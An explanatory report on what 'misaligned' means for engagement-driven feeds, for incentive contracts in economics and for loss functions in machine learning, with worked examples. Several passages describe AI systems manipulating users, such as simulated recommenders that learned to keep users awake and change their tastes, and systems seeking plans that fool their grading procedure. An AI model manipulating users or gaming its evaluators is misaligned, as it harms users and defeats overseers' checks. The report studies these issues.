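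More tempting videos may also be better, in which case the best amount of temptation isn't zero. Suppose that in the example above, a video with no moreishness has a value of 1.5, and each full point of moreishness adds 0.4. The user is then best off at a moreishness of 0.5, where she watches one video more than she wanted and has a net value of 6, compared with 5 at zero. An operator that maximized her viewing would raise moreishness to about 0.9, where she watches between 18 and 19 videos and has a net value of zero. A critic who removed everything tempting from the feed would also leave her worse off than at 0.5, though by much less.

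### When the operator means well

Kleinberg and colleagues model an operator that wants users to be happy, and they say its feed can still be bad for users. The problem therefore doesn't depend on the company profiting from a bad feed, which is the usual explanation. The operator can observe what users do but has little or no data on what the visit was worth to them, so it treats long sessions as a sign of satisfaction and optimizes for them.

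They point out that an outsider would be in the same position. A browser extension that re-ranked a feed purely for the user's benefit would also put the most engaging posts first if it had only the user's past activity to go on.

A mismatch between a feed and its users' reflective preferences is not by itself evidence that the company's interests conflict with theirs. Part of the mismatch can come from the measure used to judge the feed, and that part would remain under new managers or a new business model until someone also changed the measure. A nonprofit video service that judged itself by viewing time could have the same problem.

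The result only shows that such a gap is possible, though. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a well-meaning operator to see what goes wrong without bad motives, and they acknowledge that profit may be a large part of the problem in practice. The model also treats users' tastes as fixed and leaves out habit formation. It doesn't estimate how much of the gap on any real platform comes from the measure and how much from the motive.

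The excuse also weakens over time, because a well-meaning operator would try to find out. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways.

- Ask users after a session how they feel about it, and check whether longer sessions leave them happier.
- Ask how long they had wanted to stay, and compare the answer with how long they stayed.
- Count how many people come as well as how long they stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably moreish.
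- Insert suggested breaks. A user who is still interested will carry on, and one who was merely hooked will often leave.

The survey about happiness can mislead. At a moreishness of 0.8, the average visit is worth 1 to the user in the table. In the model, a session of nine videos leaves her about 0.3 worse off than staying away, and a session of thirty leaves her about 4.4 better off. Very long sessions mostly happen on days when her interest lasts. A survey would correctly find that the longest sessions were the most satisfying, and the operator might conclude that its videos were harmless, even though her average visit would be worth 5 without the moreishness.

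Asking a user how long she had wanted to stay works better here. If she wanted to watch ten videos and watched fourteen, she overran by four. But minimizing the overrun would be a poor goal, as Kleinberg and colleagues note. A person who never opens the app has no regrets about it, and when the more tempting videos are also better, the user is best off with a little regret.

Breaks work as a test only if they are dull. In the model, a break is an item with low value and low moreishness. The bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues studied, however, were celebrity videos, and people who saw them stayed up later.

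The number of videos suggested at once also matters. In an extended version of the model, the user chooses from several suggested videos, but if any thumbnail tempts her impulsive self, she clicks on it at once. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting her, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten. More suggestions also help her reflective self find something good. In most of the cases Kleinberg and colleagues worked out, the number of suggestions that maximized viewing was at least as high as the number that was best for the user, but they also constructed a case where it was lower.

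### Better than what?

In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender quoted their question of why recommender systems aren't already aligned and replied, "I genuinely don't know what this means." The engineer argued that the systems were already aligned in the basic sense that people would certainly prefer recommendations from Netflix or YouTube to a random selection. Beyond that, the engineer knew of no way to measure alignment, and argued that without a measure nobody could tell whether a change was progress.

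One objection is that the systems already do well against an obvious baseline, and the other is that the word "misaligned" means nothing until somebody can measure misalignment.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how people would behave if Netflix replaced its recommender. All six researchers worked for Netflix as employees or contractors. They fitted a model of viewing choices to the records of two million American users and about 7,000 titles. To check the model, they ran an experiment that randomly showed some users more of one category and others less. The correlation between how viewers switched between titles and what the model predicted was 0.86.

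| Recommendations | Estimated engagement (current system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Current system | 100 |
| Matrix factorization, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier | 96 |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | 88 |
| Random titles | 84 |

Matrix factorization predicts a person's taste from the overlap between many people's viewing records. The current system raises engagement by almost a fifth compared with random titles and by about 4% compared with its predecessor. The researchers say that these differences are large for the business, and that the current system leads people to watch a much wider range of titles than the popularity list or the older method would.

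The engineer was right that the recommendations beat random ones by this measure. But more viewing than readers may expect would continue under random recommendations, because people could still search and would still see the row of shows they had already started.

Comparing the viewers who received a recommendation with those who didn't would have exaggerated its effect. Zielnicki and colleagues found that 51% of the difference between the two groups exists because the system recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 42% comes from choosing people on whom the recommendation has an unusually strong effect, and 7% from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

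None of this shows whether viewers are better off. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that engagement and variety are good proxies for the value of recommendations to the firm, because both are associated with satisfaction and with keeping subscribers, but decline to make precise claims about the value to users. In the two-selves example, a change that cut a session from 14 videos to 11 would reduce engagement by 21% and raise the user's net value from 1 to 4. A 16% fall at Netflix could also be partly a gain for viewers, though a loss seems more likely on a service where people often choose a film deliberately.

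One reader replied to the engineer that they had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they spent more time on the site than they wanted, and that they found the news from recommenders worse than news from other sources. The reader proposed a minimal standard, by which a system is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. This standard compares the system with no recommendations instead of random ones, which is a harder test because someone can prefer good suggestions to random ones and still prefer a plain search box to either.

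Another commenter thought that beating a random selection was a very low bar and that the real task was to describe a much higher one. This commenter suggested that panels of ordinary citizens might work out the values a recommender should serve.

The right baseline depends on the decision someone has to make. For a user deciding whether to turn recommendations off, it is the service without them. For an operator choosing a ranking, or a regulator considering whether to require a change, it is the best alternative the operator could realistically build. People who call a system misaligned usually mean that something feasible would have been better by the standard they name, so showing that the system beats a random selection doesn't answer them.

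The engineer made practical points about measurement that critics of recommenders tend to skip. Few Netflix users ever rate anything, and settings that let people customize a service often fail because nobody uses them. If a service followed people's stated wishes and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear what they had really wanted. The engineer also argued that Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing, so it has reason to provide what people want if that is what they pay for.

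That last argument is partly right. A subscription is better evidence of value than an hour of viewing, but a subscriber who stays shows only that the service is worth more to her than its price. In the two-selves example, the user keeps coming back whether moreishness is zero, where she gains 5, or 0.8, where she gains 1. Cancellations are more informative across many users, because those with better things to do will leave earlier as the service gets worse.

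Alignment can have meaning without an exact measure. An operator choosing between two rankings needs to know only which is better by the standard, and a survey of how long people had wanted to stay could often settle that. Field researchers have made such comparisons on real feeds. The objection that alignment means nothing without a measure is stronger when the standard is society's interests, because people disagree about what the survey should ask.

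### Scoring conflict between agents

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure how far the parties in a situation conflict with one another instead of choosing a single standard. They object to treating humanity as if it had one set of interests. Their score depends on which parties are included and on the subject, so two parties can be aligned on one subject and misaligned on another.

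Each pair of agents gets a conflict rating from 0 (their goals are fully compatible) to 1 (their goals are mutually exclusive). Each agent also has a weight for how much it cares about the subject, and the pair's conflict rating is multiplied by the geometric mean of their two weights (the square root of their product). The misalignment score for the subject is the average of the results over all pairs.

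Kierans and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose app recommends products. When a customer orders groceries, the app suggests familiar items, which saves her time. Late at night, the same app leads her to buy discounted holiday decorations that she doesn't need, and she feels guilty and returns them. The researchers assign the following values by hand.

| Pair | Groceries: conflict | Groceries: weights | Household goods: conflict | Household goods: weights |
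|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 |

For household goods, the three pairs contribute 0.32, 0.70 and 0.25, which average 0.42. For groceries, the average is 0.09. The mean of the two subjects, 0.26, describes neither well. A single verdict on "the shopping app" would hide that the customer and the retailer agree almost completely about groceries but conflict over impulse purchases.

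The recommender counts as an agent here, with the goal of making the total at checkout as large as possible. Counting only the customer and the retailer instead would lower the score for household goods from 0.42 to 0.32. A reader who doubts that a recommender has goals can still use the table by reading "goal" as the objective that the retailer gave the recommender. The 0.3 in the last row then means that this objective doesn't quite match the retailer's own aim, which was to clear old stock.

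A conflict score of 0.9 between customer and recommender counts the same whichever one's goals prevail. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out power and treat goals as fixed at one moment. They suggest extending the method to corporations and nation-states, though their example already includes a retailer among the agents.

Averaging over all pairs causes a larger problem. If the household example had a hundred identical customers instead of one, each would still have the same late-night conflict with the app. But most pairs would consist of two customers, who have no conflict with each other, so the score would drop from 0.42 to 0.02. A platform with millions of similar users and one operator would score close to zero however badly it treated them. Someone judging such a platform would do better to report the conflict between user and operator separately from the conflict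 between user and recommender.

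## Misaligned incentives in economics

Economists studied conflicts like the one between the shopper and the retailer long before anyone called software misaligned. They asked how a person can get someone else to serve his interests when the two want different things.

### Agency theory

The standard case is an owner who hires a manager and can't see everything the manager does. The owner can tie the manager's pay to profits, but profits also depend on luck, and a manager who dislikes risk will want extra pay for bearing it.

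Stephen Ross, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, turned such cases into a general theory in a short 1973 paper. He asked which pay scheme would lead an agent to choose what the principal prefers, and saw that the question arises throughout society, not only in firms. In *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, Mitnick (2006) recalls arriving at a similar theory independently as a doctoral student in political science at the same university. Mitnick has a stake in this account, since he wants credit for half of the field's origins.

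According to Mitnick, Ross spoke of the "ice cream cone problem", the difficulty of choosing for someone without knowing what they want. A friend with no reason to act against you can still bring you the wrong flavor, so a bad choice doesn't prove that the chooser's incentives were misaligned. The well-meaning operator in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is in the friend's position.

Mitnick stressed that supervision costs money. The economist Armen Alchian had pointed out in 1965 that owners are better off not policing a manager when the policing costs more than the profits it would save. Michael Jensen and William Meckling built this into their theory of the company in a 1976 paper. People sometimes cite that paper as the origin of agency theory, wrongly in Mitnick's view.

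Jensen and Meckling start with an owner who runs his own company. If he buys a $1,000 carpet for his office, it costs him $1,000. If he has sold 60% of the shares, the carpet costs him $400 and the other shareholders $600, so he will buy carpets he would previously have done without. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares. Jensen and Meckling called such losses agency costs, which include what the principal (here, the outside shareholders) spends on monitoring, what the agent (the manager) spends to reassure the principal, and whatever loss remains once further monitoring would cost more than it saves. That remaining loss is rarely zero, so a gap between what a manager does and what shareholders want isn't evidence that anyone designed his pay badly.

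It is hard to say when economists first called interests or incentives aligned. Jensen and Meckling wrote of limiting "divergences" from the principal's interest. Harris and Raviv (1979) described work by Ross and others as an analysis of contracts that give the parties "similar attitudes toward risk". Accounting researchers in the 1990s wrote of "congruity". Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, used "alignment" for a calculable quantity. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, wrote of "misalignment" between a worker's measured performance and true contribution.

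### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr made the problem famous in his 1975 essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In one of his examples, an orphanage is meant to place children in good homes, but its director's budget and standing may grow with the number of children who live there, which gives the director a reason to delay adoptions. Kerr also compared American soldiers in the Second World War, who could go home when they had won, with those in Vietnam, who could go home when their tour of duty ended, whether or not they were winning.

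Kerr blamed a fascination with simple, "objective" criteria and too much attention to whatever is easy to see. He also listed hypocrisy, because some people who reward A want A and only claim to want B. Critics who blame a feed's operator often suspect the same hypocrisy.

The economic models of the time had no room for Kerr's folly. Gibbons summarizes the classic version, in which the agent's pay is a salary plus a share b of output, and the best share is

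b = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² is how much luck affects output, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant. If the product of the three is 1, the agent should get half of each extra dollar. In this model, output stands for everything the principal cares about apart from wages, so the principal rewards exactly what he hopes for and the only difficulty is luck. Gibbons admits to his embarrassment that the model "cannot even express Kerr's title".

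Rewarding a measure sometimes works. Gibbons cites a firm installing car windshields that switched from salaries to paying by the piece. Output rose because people worked harder and because the firm attracted workers who did well under the new scheme. He suspects few jobs are as narrow and as easy to monitor. He also describes failures, such as Sears's auto-repair shops, where mechanics sold customers unnecessary repairs.

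### Incentive compatibility

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, studied the subject from the perspective of the person who writes the rules. A set of rules is incentive compatible if each participant serves his own interests best by behaving as the designer intends. The study of such rules is called mechanism design.

A sealed-bid auction is a simple example. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. If the highest bidder pays his own bid, he should bid less than $100, because winning at $100 gains him nothing. Now suppose the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the best rival bid is $80, an honest bid of $100 wins the painting for $80, and a bid of $70 loses it. If the best rival bid is $120, an honest bid loses, and a bid of $130 wins the painting for $120, which is more than it is worth to him. The bidder can't gain by lying in either case.

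Under the second rule, the bidder still wants to pay as little as possible and the seller still wants to get as much as possible. Their interests conflict, but the bidder has no incentive to deceive. So a company's interests can be misaligned with its users' even if its incentives are not. Changing the rules may fix the incentives without changing the interests.

Models of employment use the same idea. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, treats the employer as the designer of a mechanism. The employer must take into account that a manager will choose whatever effort suits them and will turn the job down if they have a better alternative.

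### Two kinds of effort and one measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave economists a way to model the problem in Kerr's title. Their agent has several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit the simple version below to the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, who published it in 1994. George Baker, whose 1992 model also dealt with imperfect measures, later described the mismatch between a measure and the employer's goal as an angle. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) characterizes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. The version below leaves out risk.

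Suppose a teacher can spend effort on explaining the subject and on drilling old test questions. A unit of explaining is worth 2 to the school and adds 1 point to the test scores. A unit of drilling is worth 1 and adds 2 points. In Gibbons's notation, these invented numbers give value weights f = (2, 1) and measure weights g = (1, 2).

1. The school can't write a contract on the true value of the teaching, so it pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each point.
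2. Effort costs the teacher ½a₁² + ½a₂², where a₁ is explaining and a₂ is drilling. Each further unit of a task is therefore harder than the last.
3. She adds effort to each task until the next bit costs her as much as it earns. This gives a₁ = b × g₁ and a₂ = b × g₂, so the measure determines how she divides her effort and the bonus determines how hard she works.
4. The surplus is the value of the teaching minus the cost of the effort. Pay cancels out, because the teacher gains what the school spends. The surplus is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² = g₁² + g₂².
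5. The surplus is largest when b = f·g/|g|², and it is then (f·g)²/(2|g|²).
6. If the school could pay for value directly, she would choose a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, and the surplus would be |f|²/2.

Dividing the result of step 5 by that of step 6 gives the share of the possible surplus that the measure can deliver. It is

(f·g)² / (|f|² × |g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

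In the example, f·g is 4 and both |f|² and |g|² are 5, so the cosine is 0.8 and the best bonus is also 0.8. The teacher puts 0.8 into explaining and 1.6 into drilling, which produces a value of 3.2 at a cost of 1.6. The surplus is 1.6, or 64% of the possible 2.5.

Suppose instead that drilling makes pupils dislike the subject, so a unit of it is worth −1. The value weights become f = (2, −1), the measure stays the same, and f·g is 0. The table shows both cases.

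| Bonus per point | Explaining, drilling | Cost of effort | Surplus if drilling is worth 1 | Surplus if drilling is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 1.6 | 1.6, 3.2 | 6.4 | 0 | −6.4 |

When drilling does harm, the best bonus is zero. At a bonus of 1, the good the teacher does by explaining exactly cancels the harm she does by drilling, so the 2.5 units of effort are wasted. The school bears the loss, because it has to pay her enough to make the work worthwhile for her.

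The fourth column also shows that a bonus can be too strong even when the measure is fairly good, since doubling the best rate eliminates the whole surplus. But the size of the bonus alone is not very informative, because multiplying every measure weight by ten would cut the best bonus to 0.08 and change nothing else. Gibbons calls this effect scaling and treats it separately from alignment, which is the cosine.

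### Better measures and misleading ones

Gibbons and Kaplan suggest that a company could pay for a measure with a smaller angle. If the school found a test that rewarded explaining and drilling equally, with weights (1, 1), the surplus in the first case would rise from 1.6 to 2.25, so the school should be willing to pay up to 0.65 for the test.

The school could also use both tests, paying the teacher 3 for each point on the new one and deducting 1 for each point on the old one. A unit of explaining would then earn her 3 − 1 = 2 and a unit of drilling 3 − 2 = 1. These match the value weights, so she would deliver the full 2.5. The pay scheme is aligned with the school's aims even though neither test is. Whether a platform is misaligned therefore depends on its whole formula, including the negative weights, and one bad measure isn't enough to show that it is.

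The method depends on the school knowing that explaining is worth twice as much as drilling. The model assumes this knowledge, and the only difficulty is designing the contract. Companies often don't know what is valuable, and then they can't calculate the angle either.

Gibbons, drawing on Baker, explains that a measure can be highly correlated with value in past records and still be bad to reward. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, so they are correlated. But a manager whose bonus depends on earnings has reason to neglect long-term projects, which affect the share price but barely show up in this year's earnings. Similarly, viewing time on a feed and user satisfaction might both rise during holidays, but the operator could not learn from this correlation whether increasing viewing time makes anyone more satisfied.

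A company can also base pay on a supervisor's judgment. At the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, workers earn piece rates, but about half of their pay is a bonus that depends on how a supervisor rates qualities such as cooperation and dependability. No court can enforce such a bonus, so it works only if the company's reputation for paying it fairly is worth more than the money it would save by cheating.

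### Where the angle misleads

In the model, drilling more doesn't make explaining harder, and Gibbons warns that this leaves out a potentially important case. Suppose the teacher will happily work eight hours for a salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. If the school asks for six hours of explaining and two of drilling, she will agree. But any bonus for test scores, however small, gives her a reason to drill for all eight. Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for tasks that compete for attention in this way, and a fixed salary can then be better than a weak bonus. They also proposed giving the easily measured tasks to one employee with strong incentives, and the others to someone with weak ones.

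The angle also doesn't determine the loss by itself when some tasks are harder than others. By Schnedler's formula, if drilling is four times as hard for the teacher as explaining, the two lists of weights in the first case yield 74% of the possible surplus instead of 64%, although the cosine is still 0.8.

Schnedler's main result in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?* (2008) is that the best performance measure usually doesn't match the employer's values if the agent dislikes risk and luck affects the measure. Strong bonuses are expensive because the agent wants compensation for the risk, so the employer should use them on the tasks where effort responds most. The best measure therefore gives extra weight to tasks the agent finds easy. Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, but one is four times as hard for the agent. At one plausible combination of risk aversion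 and noise, by Schnedler's formula, the best measure counts the easy task two and a half times as heavily as the hard one. Someone who compared that measure with the employer's values would call it misaligned and recommend a worse one.

Teachers may also drill students for tests at a school that never pays for scores. As Kaarbøe and Olsen point out, high scores can make a teacher look talented, which may bring her a raise or a better class even if her contract includes no bonus. They also show that these career incentives can make a distorted measure useful. If a teacher's reputation already depends on one part of her work, a bonus that favors the other part can do more good than a balanced one.

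### What has to respond

The cosine compares two lists of weights and does not depend on the teacher, so the school could calculate it before hiring anyone. One could also calculate it for a feed by listing what each reaction adds to a post's score and what that reaction is worth to the user.

But a bad angle does no harm until something responds to the measure. In the second case the angle was the same at every bonus, yet the loss ranged from 0 to 6.4. A school that records test scores but neither shares nor rewards them can keep a terrible test for years without damage. A complaint about a metric should therefore also cover who or what acts on it, and how strongly.

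In economics, people or firms respond to the incentives. According to Prendergast's (1999) survey of the field, the literature's underlying assumption is that people respond to contracts that reward performance. The survey examines whether they do and whether their response is good for the firm. The teacher is an agent in this report's sense as well as the economists', because she drills her students in order to earn the bonus.

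A program that set two quantities to maximize the score minus a quadratic penalty for large values would choose 1 and 2, just as the teacher does at a bonus of 1. The teacher's wasted effort is a loss to her, but the program's penalty may not be a loss to anyone. With the value weights (2, −1), the program's choice would do neither good nor harm. If the second quantity were worth −2, the choice would cause a loss of 2. For software that costs almost nothing to run, optimizing the measure therefore achieves nothing when the score weights and value weights are at a right angle, and does harm when the angle is wider.

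Economists call incentives or measures "misaligned" even though only the parties involved have goals. Calling a bonus formula misaligned, for example, doesn't imply that the formula has goals. An economist could likewise call a ranking formula misaligned without taking a position on whether the feed is an agent.

### Hiring managers with different preferences

Two papers apply "misaligned" to people rather than to incentives. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, call a manager misaligned if, without a bonus, she would divide the company's resources differently from the way its owners want. They argue that owners should sometimes hire such a manager on purpose. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, develop the argument further.

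In the model, a manager divides a fixed budget between profits and impact, meaning the company's environmental and social effects. She knows more than the owners about where money would do the most good. The owners can reward her only through measures of profits and impact, and the measure of profits is much better.

A strong bonus for profits makes her use what she knows. A strong bonus for impact would mostly make her chase ratings, so the best contract pays well for profits and little for impact, and she spends too much on profits. Reducing the profit bonus would fix the balance, but she would use less of what she knows.

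The owners can fix the balance through hiring instead. Suppose they want the budget split evenly between profits and impact, and the bonuses move any manager's choice 15 percentage points toward profits. A manager who agrees with the owners will put 65% into profits. A manager who would have put 35% there without bonuses will put in 50%. The owners get the split they want because her preferences differ from theirs. They can then raise the profit bonus, since they are less worried that she will neglect impact.

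This conflicts with an older view that an organization should hire people who share its mission. Chaigneau and Sahuguet say that the older advice still holds when the manager has no special knowledge, and also when the measures are either useless or perfect. If the measures are useless, the owners have no reason to pay bonuses, and if they are perfect, the bonuses don't distort anything. Either way, the manager's bias has nothing to correct. A manager whose bias is too strong destroys value even when impact is hard to measure.

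Chaigneau and Sahuguet say that a misaligned manager is more valuable when departures from the owners' preferred split are costly, while Chaigneau and colleagues say that a biased manager is less valuable then. Both effects are possible, because costly departures make it more important to correct the lean toward profits but also make owners want weaker bonuses, which leaves less of a lean to correct.

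Chaigneau and colleagues use their theory to explain why companies that announce a social purpose still pay their chief executives almost entirely in shares. Critics call this greenwashing. The researchers reply that such a company may have hired a chief executive who cares a great deal about impact, and that the shares keep that enthusiasm in check. They don't test this explanation, and paying executives heavily for profits fits the critics' explanation equally well. Hiring would provide better evidence, because a company that only pretends to care about impact has little reason to seek out an executive who cares about it more than the board does, and even less reason to pay extra for one.

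## Misaligned loss functions and training setups

The managers in these models already have preferences when they are hired, and a bonus only changes how they act on them. A machine-learning model starts with no preferences, as a large set of random numbers, and training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts clicks or answers questions well. The loss function, or in reinforcement learning the reward, determines what "well" means. So when AI researchers call a loss function misaligned, they are criticizing something that shapes the whole system.

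### Bottle caps and optimizers

Most of the later debate relies on a distinction between being optimized and optimizing, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains with a bottle cap. A designer looked through possible caps and picked one that keeps water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't optimize for anything. Hubinger and colleagues think that image classifiers are generally like the cap. Training has made their errors rare, but they aren't pursuing rare errors.

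"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. You can't tell whether a system is an optimizer just by watching what it does, because even a bottle cap does very well at the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

Training might produce a network that does run such a search. There would then be two optimizers with two objectives. Programmers write the training objective, but the network's own objective is whatever happened to do well during training. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the programmers want and the training objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the network's own.

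Their example of an inner failure is a program that learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so going to the door and going to something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the program may head for the red objects. The reward was right, but the program learned something else. If the programmers had wanted the program to leave the maze, and it had learned to stand at the door collecting rewards, the failure would have been an outer one.

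The sorting step of a feed fits their definition of an optimizer surprisingly well. X's software searches a few thousand candidate posts for the ones that score highest on a formula it contains, so a system can be an optimizer in this sense without having goals in any ordinary sense. The inner alignment problem doesn't arise for this step, because programmers wrote the formula and the software uses it as written. It could arise in the model that predicts users' reactions, if that model had learned to run a search with its own objective. Critics would need evidence from inside the model to show this, and the posts at the top of a feed don't provide it. Complaints about feeds are therefore nearly always about the outer gap.

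### Judging an objective by the models it would produce

It is less clear what it means for a loss function to match an intention. Evan Hubinger considered requiring the loss to fall in exact proportion as what people value rises, but thought this was probably close to impossible to achieve. In 2020 he instead defined an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the objective its behavior reveals would not lead it to do anything people would judge bad or dangerous.

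His plainer version, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), is to suppose that training produced a model that really was trying to optimize the given loss or reward, and to ask whether you would like that model. Rewarding a system for making as many paperclips as possible fails this test, since more data would only make the system better at making paperclips.

People who take this approach judge an objective by how an agent pursuing it would behave, even though such an agent may never exist. Engagement easily fails this test, because an agent that wanted as much engagement as possible from a user, by any means available, would have reason to keep her awake and to change her tastes, as the simulated recommenders in the user tampering experiments did. This judgment requires no data from a real feed, so we learn little from it about a ranker that sorts a few thousand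 existing posts and plans nothing. Someone who argues that a feed is harming people because engagement is a misaligned objective would also have to show how strongly the feed optimizes for engagement and what it can do to increase it.

A feed also contains a second formula, the loss that trains the model to predict reactions. This loss falls as the predictions get closer to what users do. *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that many objectives of this type pass Hubinger's test, because a model that has to answer every question correctly cannot pursue anything else without making errors. If that is right, the fault lies with whoever decided to put the posts with the most predicted replies at the top, and not with a perfect predictor of replies.

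The essay makes an exception for predictions that change the outcome. A forecasting model might get the lowest loss by making forecasts that lead people to make the world more predictable. Feeds are similar, because users are shown the posts with high predictions, and what they see may change what they will like.

Whether the exception applies depends on what "optimal" means. Suppose a certain answer is always slightly wrong, but the training program always follows it with ten easy questions. A model with the lowest total loss over its lifetime would keep giving that answer, while a model that is as accurate as possible on each question would never give it. The essay's author argues in the comments that ordinary training produces the second kind, because it corrects each error and gives no credit for the easy questions. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this was probably true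 of plain training, though he wasn't sure. He expected the opposite could happen if an outer loop tuned the training settings, which is close to what Krueger and colleagues found with their copying step.

Shah also doubted that "aligned" means anything for a system that can't take dangerous actions. He asked whether an image classifier would still be outer aligned if its trainers swapped the labels for dogs and cats, or if they labeled humans as gorillas. If the answer is yes both times, outer alignment doesn't depend on whether the labels are good. If it is no both times, the original classifier wasn't aligned either, since someone could have improved its categories too.

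Shah's test also applies to feeds. An operator might train its model to predict replies when it could have trained it to predict whether users will be glad they saw a post. If both losses count as aligned because neither model would plot against anyone, then outer alignment misses most feed critics' complaint. If the loss for replies counts as misaligned because a better target exists, then so does almost every loss anyone has used. Critics can avoid both results by naming the better target and saying whom it is better for. Unlike Shah's classifier, a feed can do ordinary harm even if its model would never plot against anyone.

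### Is it nonsense to call a loss aligned?

Critics objected that Hubinger's definition would disqualify every loss function. The definition requires every optimal model to be intent aligned, but a model could memorize the right answer to every training example, score perfectly, and behave in any way on other inputs. Hubinger answered that an optimal model must give the best possible answer to every input it ever receives, including those it receives after release, so memorizing the training data isn't enough.

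This answer makes outer alignment depend on the future, because which models are optimal depends on the inputs they will receive. A feed's inputs depend partly on what it has already shown people. Hubinger conceded that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept where the original reward isn't well defined over the whole world.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the problem is talking about aligned losses at all. He distinguishes four things people mean by "loss."

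- **The computation.** A program calculates actual numbers during training, and these numbers change the model.
- **The mathematical function.** This is the ideal version of the calculation, together with an ideal set of examples, and people can prove theorems about it.
- **The representation of a goal.** Someone claims that a loss expresses an aim, such as writing good novels.
- **The thing an agent wants.** Someone describes a model that cares about making its loss small.

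Turner would still describe a loss as a computation and a mathematical function, but would drop the claim that it represents a goal. He would require people who say an agent wants low loss to explain which kind of wanting they mean. He writes that calling a loss function aligned "encourages bad habits of thought at best, and is nonsensical at worst." If someone told him they had found a loss that was perfectly aligned with writing good novels, he wouldn't know what to expect from the model.

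In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares a loss function to a chisel. Just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue, a loss doesn't have to look like the goal, provided that training with it gives the model the right habits. He also thinks that aiming for a loss that perfectly matches the goal can backfire. Suppose engineers want a system that produces diamonds, so they write a procedure that grades plans by how many diamonds they seem likely to produce. If they succeed in making the system care about the grades, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the procedure. Turner recommends that engineers describe how they want the system to think and act, and explain why their training would produce this.

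Several researchers replied that it still makes sense to ask whether a loss penalizes bad behavior. They argued that if it does, training will tend to correct the behavior given enough time, and that there is some reason to expect a model that has scored well in a wide range of situations to score well in others. One reply proposed using "outer failure" for cases in training where the system did the wrong thing and was rewarded for it, and "inner failure" for cases where it did the right thing for the wrong reason. Turner answered that one could just call the first case "bad action rewarded."

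The remaining disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, and Turner's wording is more useful for feeds. "The score gives the same credit to a reply that insults the author as to one that thanks him" is much easier to check than "The objective is misaligned", and if it is true, an operator knows what to change.

The chisel comparison fits only part of a feed, though. The loss shapes the prediction model during training, and afterward only what the model learned matters. The ranking score directly selects the posts every time someone opens the app, so if it differs from what the operator or the user wants, the list will be wrong in the same way. Someone who accepts everything Turner says about losses can therefore still call a ranking score misaligned in a definite sense.

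Another weakness of the distinction between outer and inner misalignment is that specialists apply it inconsistently. In *Pop quiz*, Shah reports asking more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify two descriptions of the same failure. Most called the shorter description outer misalignment, and almost all called the more detailed one inner misalignment. Shah concludes that sorting failures this way is misguided. Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, suggests sorting them by whether the main cause is incorrect rewards during training or the way the model generalizes from its rewards. This is clearer, but most failures have both causes to some degree.

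### When an incomplete objective makes things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) assumes that an objective leaves out some of what a person values, and works out when optimizing that objective must end badly. It sets aside the question of what a loss represents.

1. The world has several attributes that the person values, and she always prefers more of each.
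2. Resources are limited, and having more of any attribute uses some of them up. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.
3. She gives a machine an objective that counts only some of the attributes, because she can't list or measure them all.
4. The machine changes the world gradually, within the limits, until the objective is as high as it can go.

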